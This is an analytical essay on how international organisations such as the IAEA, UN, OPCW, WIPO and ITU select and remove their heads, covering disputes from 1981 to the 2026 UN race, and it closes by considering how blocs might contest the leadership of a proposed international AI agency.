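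The Board met from 18 to 20 November and did not stop the appointment. A Russian diplomat quoted in Vestnik Kavkaza's *Grossi appoints Russian specialist as his deputy* said Ukraine tried to challenge it at the closing meeting. Russian diplomats said some Western members also objected. UNN's *The head of the IAEA appointed a Russian as his deputy* (2026) reported that Ferapontov would start in early 2027. None of these reports mentions a vote. Russian officials had an interest in presenting the matter as settled, but Ukraine also treated the appointment as complete on 24 November, when it demanded that Grossi reverse it.

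Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA, Energy Ministry express outrage over appointment of Russian official* reported that Ukraine asked the Board's members to have the decision reviewed under the Statute. Ukraine cited Article VII, which makes competence and integrity the main considerations in hiring staff. But Article VII does not specify what the Board can do about a particular deputy. Members could have adopted a critical resolution, but a public vote would have forced each of them to take sides between Russia and Ukraine.

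Russia's mission noted that Soviet or Russian officials had traditionally run the department, and Amano had planned to give the post to another Russian in 2009, so the choice of a Russian is not evidence of a bargain. It is harder to explain why the post went to this particular Russian. It would help to know whether Moscow offered other names and whether Grossi asked for any.

The vacancy provides some evidence in Grossi's favour. In September 2026 the agency removed the previous Russian deputy, Mikhail Chudakov, for breaking its staff rules. Interfax-Ukraine's *Greenpeace International закликав Гроссі та 35 країн-членів Ради керуючих МАГАТЕ не допустити* (2026) reported this as the origin of the dispute. A candidate simply courting Russia would hardly have wanted to remove one of its officials during his campaign, although he might have wanted to repair the damage afterwards. The appointment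 also risked offending Britain and France, which have vetoes too.

The timing was a mistake even if there was no bargain. The outgoing Secretary-General's term ended on 31 December and Ferapontov was not due to start until 2027, so Grossi could probably have waited until the UN contest ended without much harm to the department.

### Three explanations for a helpful winner

When a Director General does what some government wants, there are at least three possible reasons, and each should leave a different pattern.

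| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Governments chose someone who already agreed with them | He acts this way from the start and continues after his last election, even if their policy changes |
| He wants another term | He becomes more helpful before the Board's decision and less helpful after it |
| He wants a higher post | He helps the governments that control that post, including former opponents, and stops when the contest ends |

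Amano's prior agreement with his backers best explains his record. The harder line on Iran appeared in his first report, long before he needed votes again, and he kept to his view of the job after American policy changed. Such agreement is also enough to cause a proxy contest, because governments do not need a promise from a candidate, or a way to enforce one, if they can choose someone whose judgement they already trust.

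The evidence that pressure before reappointment sways a Director General is weaker. The United States put pressure on ElBaradei in 2004 and 2005, but he did not change his position, probably because he knew he had the votes to win. An incumbent with less support might have given way. Researchers could test this by comparing reports on the same country in the year before and the year after each reappointment, allowing for changes in what inspectors found. Early drafts would be even more useful, because they would show what the Director General added to his staff's work or took out.

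Governments may ask for posts instead of softer reports. In 1966 an unnamed source told American intelligence that the Soviet Union would support U Thant's re-election as UN Secretary-General, although it did not think highly of him. The US State Department's *Intelligence Information Cable* adds that Moscow wanted several senior Americans and Western Europeans removed from his staff. Appointments attract less attention than a change in an inspection report, so governments are more likely to bargain over them.

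Only Grossi's case tests whether the hope of a higher post affects a Director General's conduct, and the result is not yet clear. If he loses the UN contest and stays in Vienna until his term ends in December 2027, a suddenly harder line on Russia in that last year would suggest that the campaign had held him back. If he wins, outsiders will have to rely on the agency's records of how it filled the post.

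### What protects a Director General's independence

The voting rules give the winner some protection from pressure by his backers. Because the ballot is secret, he cannot be sure who voted for him, and governments cannot prove that they did. Amano could not identify all the governments that had voted against him. The two-thirds rule also makes it hard to win with only one group's votes, so most winners have supporters who want different things from them.

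The staff are another check on the Director General. Inspectors record their measurements, and a Director General who changed a finding would risk a leak or a resignation. By tradition, nobody from a recognised nuclear-weapon state heads the safeguards department. But a strong staff gives governments a reason to compete for posts below Director General. In July 2009 the American embassy was already counting the Americans in each department and recommending that Washington take a direct part in choosing the next deputy for safety and security.

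A two-term limit would remove the pressure to win reappointment during the second term, and a single longer term would remove it altogether. But an official who must leave on a fixed date has more reason to look for the next job. In July 2009 Amano asked the Americans to delay proposing a term limit until he had chosen his deputies, because he feared the G77 would link the limit to those appointments.

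The Board could deal with that problem directly by requiring a Director General who runs for another international post to postpone senior appointments until the contest ends. It could go further and make him step aside during the campaign. But an acting head would then run the agency, perhaps for a year, and might want the job permanently, as Cornel Feruta did in 2019.

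## How do other international bodies choose their heads?

The UN Security Council gives five governments a veto over the choice of Secretary-General, and by early December 2026 ten informal polls had not produced a candidate acceptable to all five. Two technology bodies, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), decide by simple majority, and each settled a contest between rival powers in a day. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a rule closer to the IAEA's. In 2002 its members dismissed their Director-General in the middle of his term by a two-thirds vote.

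### The veto at the United Nations

Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the 15-member Security Council. The Charter leaves out most of the details, which Göweil's *Procedures for the appointment of the Secretary-General* explains. The Council decides in private and has always put forward only one name, as the Assembly asked it to do in 1946. The five-year term and the two-term limit are set by practice.

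A candidate for UN Secretary-General needs nine of the 15 votes in the Security Council, and none of the permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) may vote against. Nine votes is 60 per cent, less than the two-thirds the IAEA requires. But one permanent member can block a candidate, whereas at the IAEA it usually takes 12 governments.

In November 1996 Boutros Boutros-Ghali won 14 of the 15 Security Council votes for a second term as Secretary-General, but the United States vetoed him. When it opposed ElBaradei in 2005, it had no veto and only one of the 35 votes on the IAEA Board. John Bolton, who led the campaign against ElBaradei, worked to elect Ban Ki-moon as Secretary-General a year later. Regroup Playbook's *Less Solid Things* quotes his description of the UN process as "essentially a Perm Five decision".

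### How the UN escaped its deadlock in 1981

A month after the IAEA's Board settled on Blix, the Security Council also began a deadlock, over who should be UN Secretary-General. Kurt Waldheim of Austria wanted a third term, which no Secretary-General had had. His rival was Salim Ahmed Salim, Tanzania's foreign minister, whom the African states and the Non-Aligned Movement supported. On 27 October Salim won 11 votes and Waldheim 10, enough for either to win without a veto. But the United States vetoed Salim, whom the Reagan administration considered an anti-American radical, and China vetoed Waldheim because it wanted someone from the developing world.

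By 17 November the Council had voted 16 times without breaking the deadlock. Waldheim always received at least nine votes, and Salim usually received eight or nine. Salim would not withdraw unless Waldheim did, and the developing countries would not nominate anyone else while Salim was running.

Olara Otunnu, the Ugandan ambassador who had led Salim's campaign, became president of the Council in December. He persuaded both men to stand aside so that the Council could consider other candidates. He then held what he called "straw ballots", with only two people from each delegation in the room and no interpreters. According to Regroup Playbook, he told the delegates that the test "had no meaning". Members could "encourage" or "discourage" each candidate, and the permanent members used ballots of a different colour, so the Council could see which candidates faced a veto before anyone cast one.

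In the 1981 contest for UN Secretary-General, the Soviet Union objected to Shridath Ramphal of Guyana and to Prince Sadruddin Aga Khan, a former UN High Commissioner for Refugees, and China opposed Jorge Illueca because of Panama's relations with Taiwan, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *La lección de 1981*. The Aga Khan came first in the Security Council's straw poll on 11 December with nine votes. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru had eight, but no permanent member opposed him. Olara Otunnu, the Council's president, moved straight to a formal ballot, which Pérez de Cuéllar won by 10 votes to 1, with four abstentions. The Council then recommended him unanimously.

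The straw poll, which gets much of the credit, could work only because Waldheim and Salim had dropped out. If they had stayed in the race, it would have revealed two vetoes that everyone already knew about. Pérez de Cuéllar's selection was also less surprising than it seemed. He stayed in Lima and did not campaign, but Peru's foreign ministry had been considering his candidacy since early 1981, according to El Comercio's *New York, 1981 (La historia secreta de una elección en Naciones Unidas)* (2026), a memoir by a Peruvian diplomat who took part.

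Blix could win the IAEA Board's vote that year without Siazon withdrawing, because enough of Siazon's supporters could abandon him. In the UN Security Council, the American and Chinese vetoes would have stood even if every other government had changed its vote.

### The 2026 race for Secretary-General

Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi in December 2025, and the Council held its first straw poll on 30 July 2026. Members can also choose "no opinion", an option the Council added in 2006. The results are officially secret but leak within hours.

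In some of the polls, the permanent members vote on red ballots, which show how many of them oppose a candidate but not which ones. The Council used red ballots in the sixth poll, on 16 October. Xinhua's *Security Council holds 8th straw poll on candidates for next UN chief* (2026) reported that the Council returned to identical ballots for the next two polls after new candidates entered. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, entered after the sixth poll, and Feridun Sinirlioğlu, a former Turkish foreign minister, entered after the seventh.

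The table gives the four leading candidates' leaked results in the three polls with red ballots. Each entry shows "encourage" votes, then "discourage" votes, with the number of permanent members among the opponents in brackets.

| Candidate | 16 October | 20 November | 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 9–5 (2) | 10–4 (2) | 11–4 (2) |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | Not yet a candidate | 7–6 (3) | 8–5 (1) |
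| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8–6 (2) | 6–6 (2) | 8–7 or 8–5 (2) |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina | 8–6 (2) | 8–6 (3) | 7–8 (3) |

Grossi's best results came in the two polls with identical ballots. In the eighth, on 5 November, he had nine votes for and four against, enough for a recommendation if no permanent member was among the four. In the ninth, on 20 November, three permanent members opposed him, a figure diplomats confirmed to Reuters, according to The Times of Israel's *Three veto-wielding Security Council members said to oppose UAE diplomat’s candidacy*. Every other candidate had at least two permanent members against them in that poll.

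In the tenth poll, on 30 November, Grossi had more opponents than supporters for the first time since early October. *ΟΗΕ* (enikos.gr, 2026) reports seven votes for him and eight against. Two permanent members supported him and three opposed him. No report identifies the three, so we cannot tell whether the dispute over his Russian deputy lost him a vote.

Grynspan, who heads the UN's trade and development body, came first again. Nusseibeh made the largest gain. According to enikos.gr, only one permanent member now opposed her, while two supported her and two had no opinion. A diplomat told The National that the opponent was probably Britain (*UAE's Nusseibeh makes gains in race to become next UN leader*, 2026). She was still one vote short of the nine she needed. Rodrigues Birkett had seven opponents according to enikos.gr, but five according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed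 on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. All five permanent members opposed Otunnu, who invented the UN's straw poll.

The vetoes do not seem to follow the usual division between Russia and the West. The Times of Israel cited reports that Russia and the United States both opposed Grynspan and supported Nusseibeh. If so, Nusseibeh's three opponents in the ninth poll were China, France and Britain. These attributions are guesses, because red ballots do not show which country cast them. The public objections to the two women also differ. Some Republican lawmakers want the United States to veto Grynspan over her alleged views on abortion. Human rights groups object to Nusseibeh because of accusations, which her government denies, that it has armed a paramilitary force in Sudan.

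By 4 December the Council had not agreed on anyone. Lewis Brown, the Liberian ambassador who became its president on 1 December, promised to consult all 15 members but gave no date for another poll, allAfrica reported. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, had already raised the possibility of a caretaker if the Council could not agree by the end of the month. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, had expected a deal before Christmas but told reporters that a vacancy was becoming more credible by the day.

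It is not unusual for the Council to decide in December. It chose Waldheim on 21 December 1971 and Kofi Annan on 13 December 1996. But the 2026 race has had ten polls, equalling the record set in 1996, and the deadlock is harder to resolve than the one in 1981, which ended when the two leaders stood aside. JNS's *Race for top UN job still murky in home stretch* reports that Waltz urged the weaker candidates to withdraw after the ninth poll. If they did, Grynspan would still face two possible vetoes and Nusseibeh one.

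Under the IAEA's rule, Grynspan's 11 votes to 4 would be a two-thirds majority, and so would Grossi's 9 to 4 on 5 November. This does not prove that either would have won an IAEA election, because a member can encourage several candidates in a straw poll, and governments might vote differently if the result were binding. Conversely, American diplomats believed that Russia and China had opposed Amano in March 2009, and under the UN's rule either country could have blocked him, however many votes he won.

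### When the General Assembly went around the veto

The General Assembly has twice kept the UN running when the Security Council could not agree. In 1950 the Soviet Union refused to give Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, a second term, so the Assembly extended his term by three years on its own authority. The Soviet Union then stopped treating him as Secretary-General, and he announced his resignation in 1952. Sigvard Eklund faced a similar boycott at the IAEA in 1961, but the Soviet Union soon dropped it. He had been appointed through the IAEA's normal procedure, which may have made him easier to accept, but superpower relations had also changed by then.

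The second occasion came in September 1961, when Dag Hammarskjöld died in office. The Soviet Union wanted a group of three to run the UN, much as it had proposed a "troika" for the IAEA. Governments compromised on U Thant of Burma, whom the Assembly appointed as acting Secretary-General for the rest of Hammarskjöld's term and who later received a term of his own. Agreeing on a temporary head gave the Soviet Union time to drop its larger demand, but it depended on finding someone both superpowers could accept. A caretaker in 2027 would also give the permanent members time, but might reduce the pressure on them to agree.

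### The dismissal of José Bustani

The OPCW checks that states destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was its first Director-General. In 2000, a year before his first term ended, the members unanimously gave him a second four-year term. Early in 2002 the United States demanded that he resign.

American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging money, demoralising his staff and starting ill-considered initiatives without consulting governments. The organisation was short of money, though partly because members, including the United States, had been slow to pay. Bustani believed Washington opposed him because he was trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have opened the country to his inspectors, and American officials feared this would weaken their case for war. The two explanations could both be true. Bolton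 handled the matter for the State Department.

The United States first tried to remove Bustani through the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. In March 2002, 17 members supported a motion of no confidence, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion failed because the Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, in which every member state has a vote. On 22 April the Conference dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

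The Conference also required two-thirds, but only of the votes cast for or against. The 48 governments that voted to dismiss Bustani were fewer than half of the 98 that took part. The motion would have failed again under the Executive Council's counting method, and the Council would have easily passed the March motion, by 17 votes to 5, under the Conference's method. The treatment of abstentions therefore mattered more than the size of the required majority. It also suited governments that did not want to defend Bustani against the United States or vote to dismiss him.

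Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment cases from many international bodies. In July 2003, the tribunal set aside the dismissal (Judgment 2232). It held that member states could not end a fixed term at will, because this would expose international officials to political pressure. It said grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair procedure in which the official could answer the charges before an independent body. The tribunal awarded Bustani his pay for the rest of the term and 50,000 euros in moral damages.

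He did not get his post back. Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina had already held it for a year. A government can therefore still remove the head of an organisation if it finds the votes and the organisation pays compensation afterwards. The ruling offers more protection to a head who wants to resist early pressure to resign, because it establishes that a vote of no confidence is not by itself a lawful ground for removal. It also applies beyond The Hague, since the IAEA, WIPO and the ITU accept the same tribunal's jurisdiction.

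The judgment does not protect a head who wants another term, because nobody has a right to reappointment. Opposing ElBaradei's third term was therefore legally safer for the United States than dismissing him, but it let governments wait until the end of his second term before taking a position. Bustani's case also shows that a unanimous appointment offers little security, since he lost his post less than two years after every member state had agreed to keep him.

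### WIPO in 2020

WIPO, a UN agency in Geneva, runs the system that lets inventors seek patents in many countries with a single application. Its Coordination Committee, which had 83 members in 2020, nominates a Director General by simple majority, and WIPO's General Assembly then appoints the nominee.

The leading candidates to head WIPO in 2020 were Daren Tang, who headed Singapore's intellectual property office, and Wang Binying, a Chinese national and WIPO deputy director general. The United States campaigned openly against Wang. Its officials accused China's government of stealing intellectual property and argued that one of its nationals should therefore not be in charge of the world's patent applications. Chinese nationals already headed four of the UN's 15 specialised agencies. China replied that Wang was qualified and had decades of experience at WIPO, and accused the United States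 of pressuring other governments.

On 4 March Tang won the final ballot by 55 votes to 28, and the General Assembly approved his appointment in May. This was much closer to an open proxy contest than the IAEA's 2019 election, although the United States had no candidate of its own and supported Tang, a Singaporean. Because the ballot was secret and Tang was a strong candidate himself, the result does not show how many governments were voting against China.

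Tang won 55 of the 83 votes cast, one short of the two-thirds majority the IAEA requires. Under that rule, WIPO could have spent weeks looking for one member to change its vote, as the IAEA's Board did in 2009, and both powers would have had a reason to increase the pressure. WIPO avoided this because it required only a simple majority, although a third of the committee had wanted someone else.

### The ITU in 2022 and 2026

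The ITU coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets technical standards for telecommunications. All its member states can vote for its Secretary-General by secret ballot at a conference held every four years, and a candidate needs a simple majority to win.

The ITU's 2022 election, held in Bucharest, was between an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, and a Russian, Rashid Ismailov. Bogdan-Martin had run the ITU's development bureau, and Ismailov was a former deputy minister who had also worked in the telecommunications industry. Russia wanted states to have more control over how the internet is run, partly through the ITU, while the United States defended the existing arrangement, in which companies and technical organisations share that work with governments. Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25.

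The vote took place seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which had reduced Russia's support in elections across the UN system, so the result is not a clear measure of governments' views on the internet. A less isolated government with the same policy might have done better. Bogdan-Martin was also an experienced insider, so some governments may have given little weight to either dispute.

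Doreen Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed for a second term as ITU Secretary-General in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. She received 164 of the 173 votes cast in Doha on 12 November, according to an ITU announcement in Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026). That was 25 more votes than in 2022, but the increase is not a good measure of how her support changed, because her opponents had no other candidate to vote for in 2026.

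The same conference filled other posts and seats, so a government that could not win the top post at the ITU could still gain something from the election. China won a seat on the 48-member ITU Council and another for one of its nationals on the board that oversees the radio regulations. Russia, which had lost its Council seat in 2022, was not among the five countries elected from Eastern Europe and Northern Asia, according to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026).

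### The rules side by side

| Body | Who chooses | Votes needed | Veto | Ballot | Term limit | Means of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Board of 35, then General Conference | Two-thirds of votes for or against in the Board | None | Secret, unless the Board agrees without a vote | None; four-year terms | None in the Statute |
| UN | Security Council of 15, then General Assembly | Nine in the Council | Five permanent members | Secret, but results leak | Two five-year terms, by custom | None in the Charter |
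| OPCW | Executive Council of 41, then Conference | Two-thirds of all Council members, then two-thirds of votes for or against in the Conference | None | Usually no formal vote | Two four-year terms | None in the convention; the Conference's vote of 2002 was unlawful |
| WIPO | Coordination Committee (83 members in 2020), then General Assembly | Simple majority in the committee | None | Secret | Two six-year terms | None in its convention |
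| ITU | All member states | Simple majority | None | Secret | Two four-year terms | None in its constitution |

The contests lasted longest where the fewest governments could block a candidate. At the UN, one permanent member can do so. The 1981 deadlock there lasted more than six weeks, and the 2026 race was still undecided four months after the first poll. At the IAEA, blocking a candidate takes about 12 governments, and the Board needed over three months to choose in 2009 but 19 days in 2019. At WIPO and the ITU, where it takes half the votes, each contest lasted a day.

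But a veto does not always cause a deadlock. The Council agreed on António Guterres in 2016 after six straw polls, because no permanent member was determined to stop him. Deadlock also requires governments that would rather elect nobody than accept the other side's candidate. The Board's rule was the same in March 2009, when Minty's supporters felt that way, and in 2019, when most of Feruta's did not.

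A simple majority carries the greatest risk of electing a head whom a large minority rejects, because a candidate can win with barely more than half the votes. In these elections, however, the minorities were not much larger than at the IAEA. About 34 per cent of the WIPO committee voted against Tang in the final ballot, compared with 32 per cent of the votes counted against Amano in 2009 and 29 per cent against Grossi in 2019. Bogdan-Martin's opponent in 2022 received only 15 per cent of the votes for the two candidates.

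Because of the veto, a new Secretary-General starts with at least the toleration of every permanent member of the Security Council, even if six of its 15 members are opposed. The IAEA's rule gives no such assurance, as the Soviet walkout of 1961 showed. That assurance may be worth a longer deadlock to an organisation that cannot work without a particular government, but probably not to one that mainly needs someone in charge.

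These comparisons rest on a handful of contests, chosen because governments fought over them, and the bodies differ in much more than their rules. The UN has the most important post, so governments might hold out longer there under any rule. The five powers also insisted on a veto in 1945 because so much was at stake, and the importance of the post may therefore explain both the rule and the deadlocks. A fairer test would follow one organisation before and after it changed its rule, while the stakes stayed much the same, but none of these elections allows that.

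## Could the choice of an AI agency's head become a contest between blocs?

No international agency inspects AI developers as the IAEA inspects nuclear plants, so governments have not yet fought over who should lead one. If they created such an agency, they would have good reason to fight, because its head would influence which AI systems companies and armies could build. But the rival powers would first have to join the same body. In 2026 China founded an AI organisation with no G7 or EU country among its original signatories, and the United States voted against the members of a purely advisory UN panel.

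### What the proposals say about a head

In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support for an AI organisation similar to the IAEA. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) noted that few people had tried to draft one, and offered a draft treaty that borrowed principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Other scholars looked beyond nuclear and chemical weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, lists Ho and colleagues (2023) among those who drew on bodies such as the UN's civil aviation organisation, its climate science panel and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

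The IAEA has remained a common model for AI agency proposals. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Robinson (2025) proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency convened by the UN, with the United States and China starting negotiations at once and setting up a first version by 2028. In November 2026, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) again recommended learning from the IAEA's mix of inspections and technical assistance.

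*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes detailed clauses on the head of an AI agency. It is a draft treaty by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation, and would halt work towards artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

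Article III of the MIRI draft creates an Executive Council that starts with two members, the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council does the agency's daily work. The Council appoints this body's Director-General for four years, can renew the appointment once and can recall the Director-General at any time. The Council needs consensus for every "proactive" decision, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions.

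Article III has no rules on who may nominate a candidate or whether an American or Chinese national could serve. It sets no grounds for recall and designates no acting head. These gaps matter because either country could leave the post empty by rejecting every candidate. Recall also seems to require consensus, so a head that one country had come to distrust could finish the term as long as the other country was satisfied. The distrustful country could still veto the technical body's decisions and refuse a second term. If the United States had held such a veto in 2005, it could have blocked ElBaradei's reappointment on its own.

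As an appointing body, the Council is more like a UN Security Council with only two permanent members than like the Board of Governors, which it emulates according to the draft's commentary. Under the draft, negotiators would decide which other countries join, and each new member would also have a veto.

### What would make the post valuable

The head's authority to change technical limits could affect the two powers very differently. The MIRI draft bans training runs, which set an AI model's parameters, if they take more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and it puts those above 10²² under supervision. China's DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so both would have exceeded the limit.

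The Director-General can change these limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change needs the Council's approval to last beyond thirty days, but thirty days is long enough to interrupt a rival's project. It is also unclear from Article III whether one Council member could veto the change sooner.

The limits would need frequent revision. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. If this continued, keeping the permitted capability constant would mean lowering the limit by a factor of 81 during one four-year term, from 10²⁴ almost to 10²², where supervision begins. Countries would disagree about the pace, because a limit on computation is hardest on those with the most chips and easiest on those with the most efficient methods.

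The agency would also hold valuable secrets. Article IV requires a country to give the technical body access to all the training code and data before a supervised run starts. Staff would work under supervision with their access logged, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. But a careless head, or one loyal to a single government, could still do great damage. The United States made a similar argument in 2020 against letting a Chinese national run WIPO. Companies from other countries would also worry because the technical body would share information about declared runs with Washington and Beijing.

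Choosing inspectors would matter less under this draft than at the IAEA. Every supervised run needs written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. These inspectors represent their governments, so the Director-General has little to gain by favouring one nationality. The Director-General can still create and close technical divisions, however, and the technical body keeps the list of approved training methods. If an agency's head hired all its inspectors, as at the IAEA, governments would compete for those posts as well.

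A finding that a country had broken the rules would have the most serious consequences. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes to refer serious or repeated violations to a multilateral enforcement body, as the IAEA's Board reports to the Security Council. Member states might respond with export controls or by cutting off access to shared computing power. The MIRI draft presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without authorisation intends to build superintelligence. Its proposed responses begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other means of disrupting the project. Even if a council made the final decision, it would probably start from the agency head's report, so governments would care about the wording, as they do with IAEA reports.

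### The vote on the UN's AI panel

Early in 2026, the UN General Assembly held a recorded vote on appointments to a scientific panel it had created the year before to report annually on AI's risks and benefits. Secretary-General Guterres had recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and the United States asked for a vote on the list, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

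The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. According to the United Nations meeting record, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 members neither voted nor abstained. Newsday reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote.

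The United States stood almost alone, so this was not a contest between blocs. An American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, so the objection was to the panel itself rather than to particular scientists. A government with that view would be more likely to stay out of an AI agency than to campaign over who leads it.

Ukraine's abstention is closer to the IAEA disputes. According to *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, Ukraine was concerned about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions. If that is right, a government objected to one person's loyalties even on a panel with no binding powers. The objection had little effect because the Assembly voted on a list of 40 people, which had room for many nationalities, whereas an agency has only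 one head.

### China's organisation and the dialogue with Washington

The blocs could avoid such a contest by forming separate organizations, as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) shows. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Caixin Global (2026) described it as an intergovernmental body outside the UN system and named Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia among its members. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, in The Business Times, noted that none of the 29 belonged to the EU or the G7.

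In August, SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance. Thirty-eight states had joined by the time China became the first to ratify the agreement. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China would run the organisation's operations for the time being, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The members may still compete over the permanent leadership, but the United States has no vote there, and China's temporary role puts it in a strong position to influence the choice.

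Meanwhile, the United States and China have started to deal with each other directly. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would cover ways to test advanced models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

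After meeting Xi Jinping in November, President Trump said the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported he gave no details. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* also quoted Trump's opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

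A dialogue between two governments does not need a neutral head. If it grew into an agency, it would resemble the two-member council in the MIRI draft more than the IAEA's Board. But Trump's dislike of international regulation makes such an agency unlikely under his administration, and the "guardrails" could remain promises that each country checks for itself.

### Two possible divisions

If the United States and China led opposing blocs, each bloc would fear a head who favoured the other. The two countries would be on the same side if the split were between the countries that build advanced AI and everyone else, since both have laboratories to protect from inspectors and might want to keep advanced chips and models away from others.

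Some signs point to the second division. At his November press conference, Trump described the United States and China as the only leading players in the field, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Under the MIRI draft, other countries can attend the Council's discussions only if its two members choose them. Countries outside the treaty lose access to AI chips that could help build superintelligence.

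Many governments would find this hard to accept. Guterres told the conference at which China launched WAICO that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for all countries to have fair and affordable access to models and computing power, Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported. Developing countries at the IAEA made much the same demand about nuclear technology.

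China belongs to both sides. It is one of the two leading AI producers, but it negotiates alongside the Group of 77 at the UN, and Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the Global South. An election might therefore set the United States and its allies against China and many developing countries, as American diplomats believed happened at the IAEA in 2009. That alignment would be more likely if the main issue were access to technology, but if it were inspections of Chinese laboratories, China would have more in common with the United States.

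### An invented council of 35

The voting rule would determine how much influence each bloc had over the choice. Suppose an agency has a council of 35 members, as the IAEA does. Fourteen members, including power A itself, lean toward A. Nine, including power B, lean toward B, and the other twelve lean toward neither. To begin with, suppose that every member votes and that each power's supporters vote with it.

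| Rule | A's 14 | B's 9 | The 12 unaligned | A's and B's camps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority: 18 votes elect, 18 block | Elect or block with 4 of the unaligned | Elect or block with 9 of the unaligned | Elect or block with 6 votes from the camps | Elect with 23 |
| Two-thirds: 24 votes elect, 12 block | Block alone; elect with 10 of the unaligned | Block with 3 of the unaligned; cannot elect even with all 12 | Block alone; elect with 12 votes from the camps | One vote short of electing |
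| Simple majority, with a veto for A and B | A blocks alone; the camp elects with 4 of the unaligned unless B objects | B blocks alone; the camp elects with 9 of the unaligned unless A objects | Cannot block alone; elect with 6 votes from the camps unless A or B objects | Elect with 23 |

Under a simple majority, A needs only four of the twelve unaligned members. It could offer aid or posts to the four easiest to persuade and ignore the rest. B needs nine, so it would usually lose, and it might leave the agency if A's candidates kept winning.

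Under the two-thirds rule, A must win ten unaligned members to elect anyone, while B needs only three to stop it. B cannot elect its own candidate without help from A's camp, so its best result is a compromise or a deadlock. The election would probably be long and end with a head who was neither power's first choice.

Abstentions change these figures if the council counts only votes for and against, as the IAEA's Board does. A's candidate could then win with four unaligned votes if the other eight unaligned members abstained, because 18 votes to 9 is exactly two-thirds. If one unaligned member voted against, A would need six of the others, and if two did, it would need eight. Three votes against would defeat A's candidate however the rest voted. Both powers would therefore lobby hardest over whether unaligned members abstained or voted no.

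The two-thirds rule also protects the unaligned members from a deal between the powers, which could ignore them if a simple majority were enough. If A and B agreed on a candidate and all twelve unaligned members objected, the vote would be 23 to 12, the same score that left Amano one vote short in 2009. If one of the twelve abstained instead, the candidate would be elected, as Amano was after one member abstained.

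With a veto, neither power has to accept a head it rejects, but unaligned members cannot stop a candidate both powers support or settle a dispute between them. If the council combined the veto with a two-thirds majority, both powers and at least some unaligned members would have to tolerate a new head, but governments would also have more ways to block the appointment than under any of the other rules.

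The veto becomes more dangerous if it also covers findings and inspections. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that, in the nuclear field, states with vetoes have been able to shield themselves and their allies from sanctions. Article III of the MIRI draft lets the Executive Council approve challenge inspections, which one country requests when it suspects another. Taken by itself, the consensus rule would let either power block an inspection of its own laboratories. Governments could reduce this danger by limiting the veto to appointing the head.

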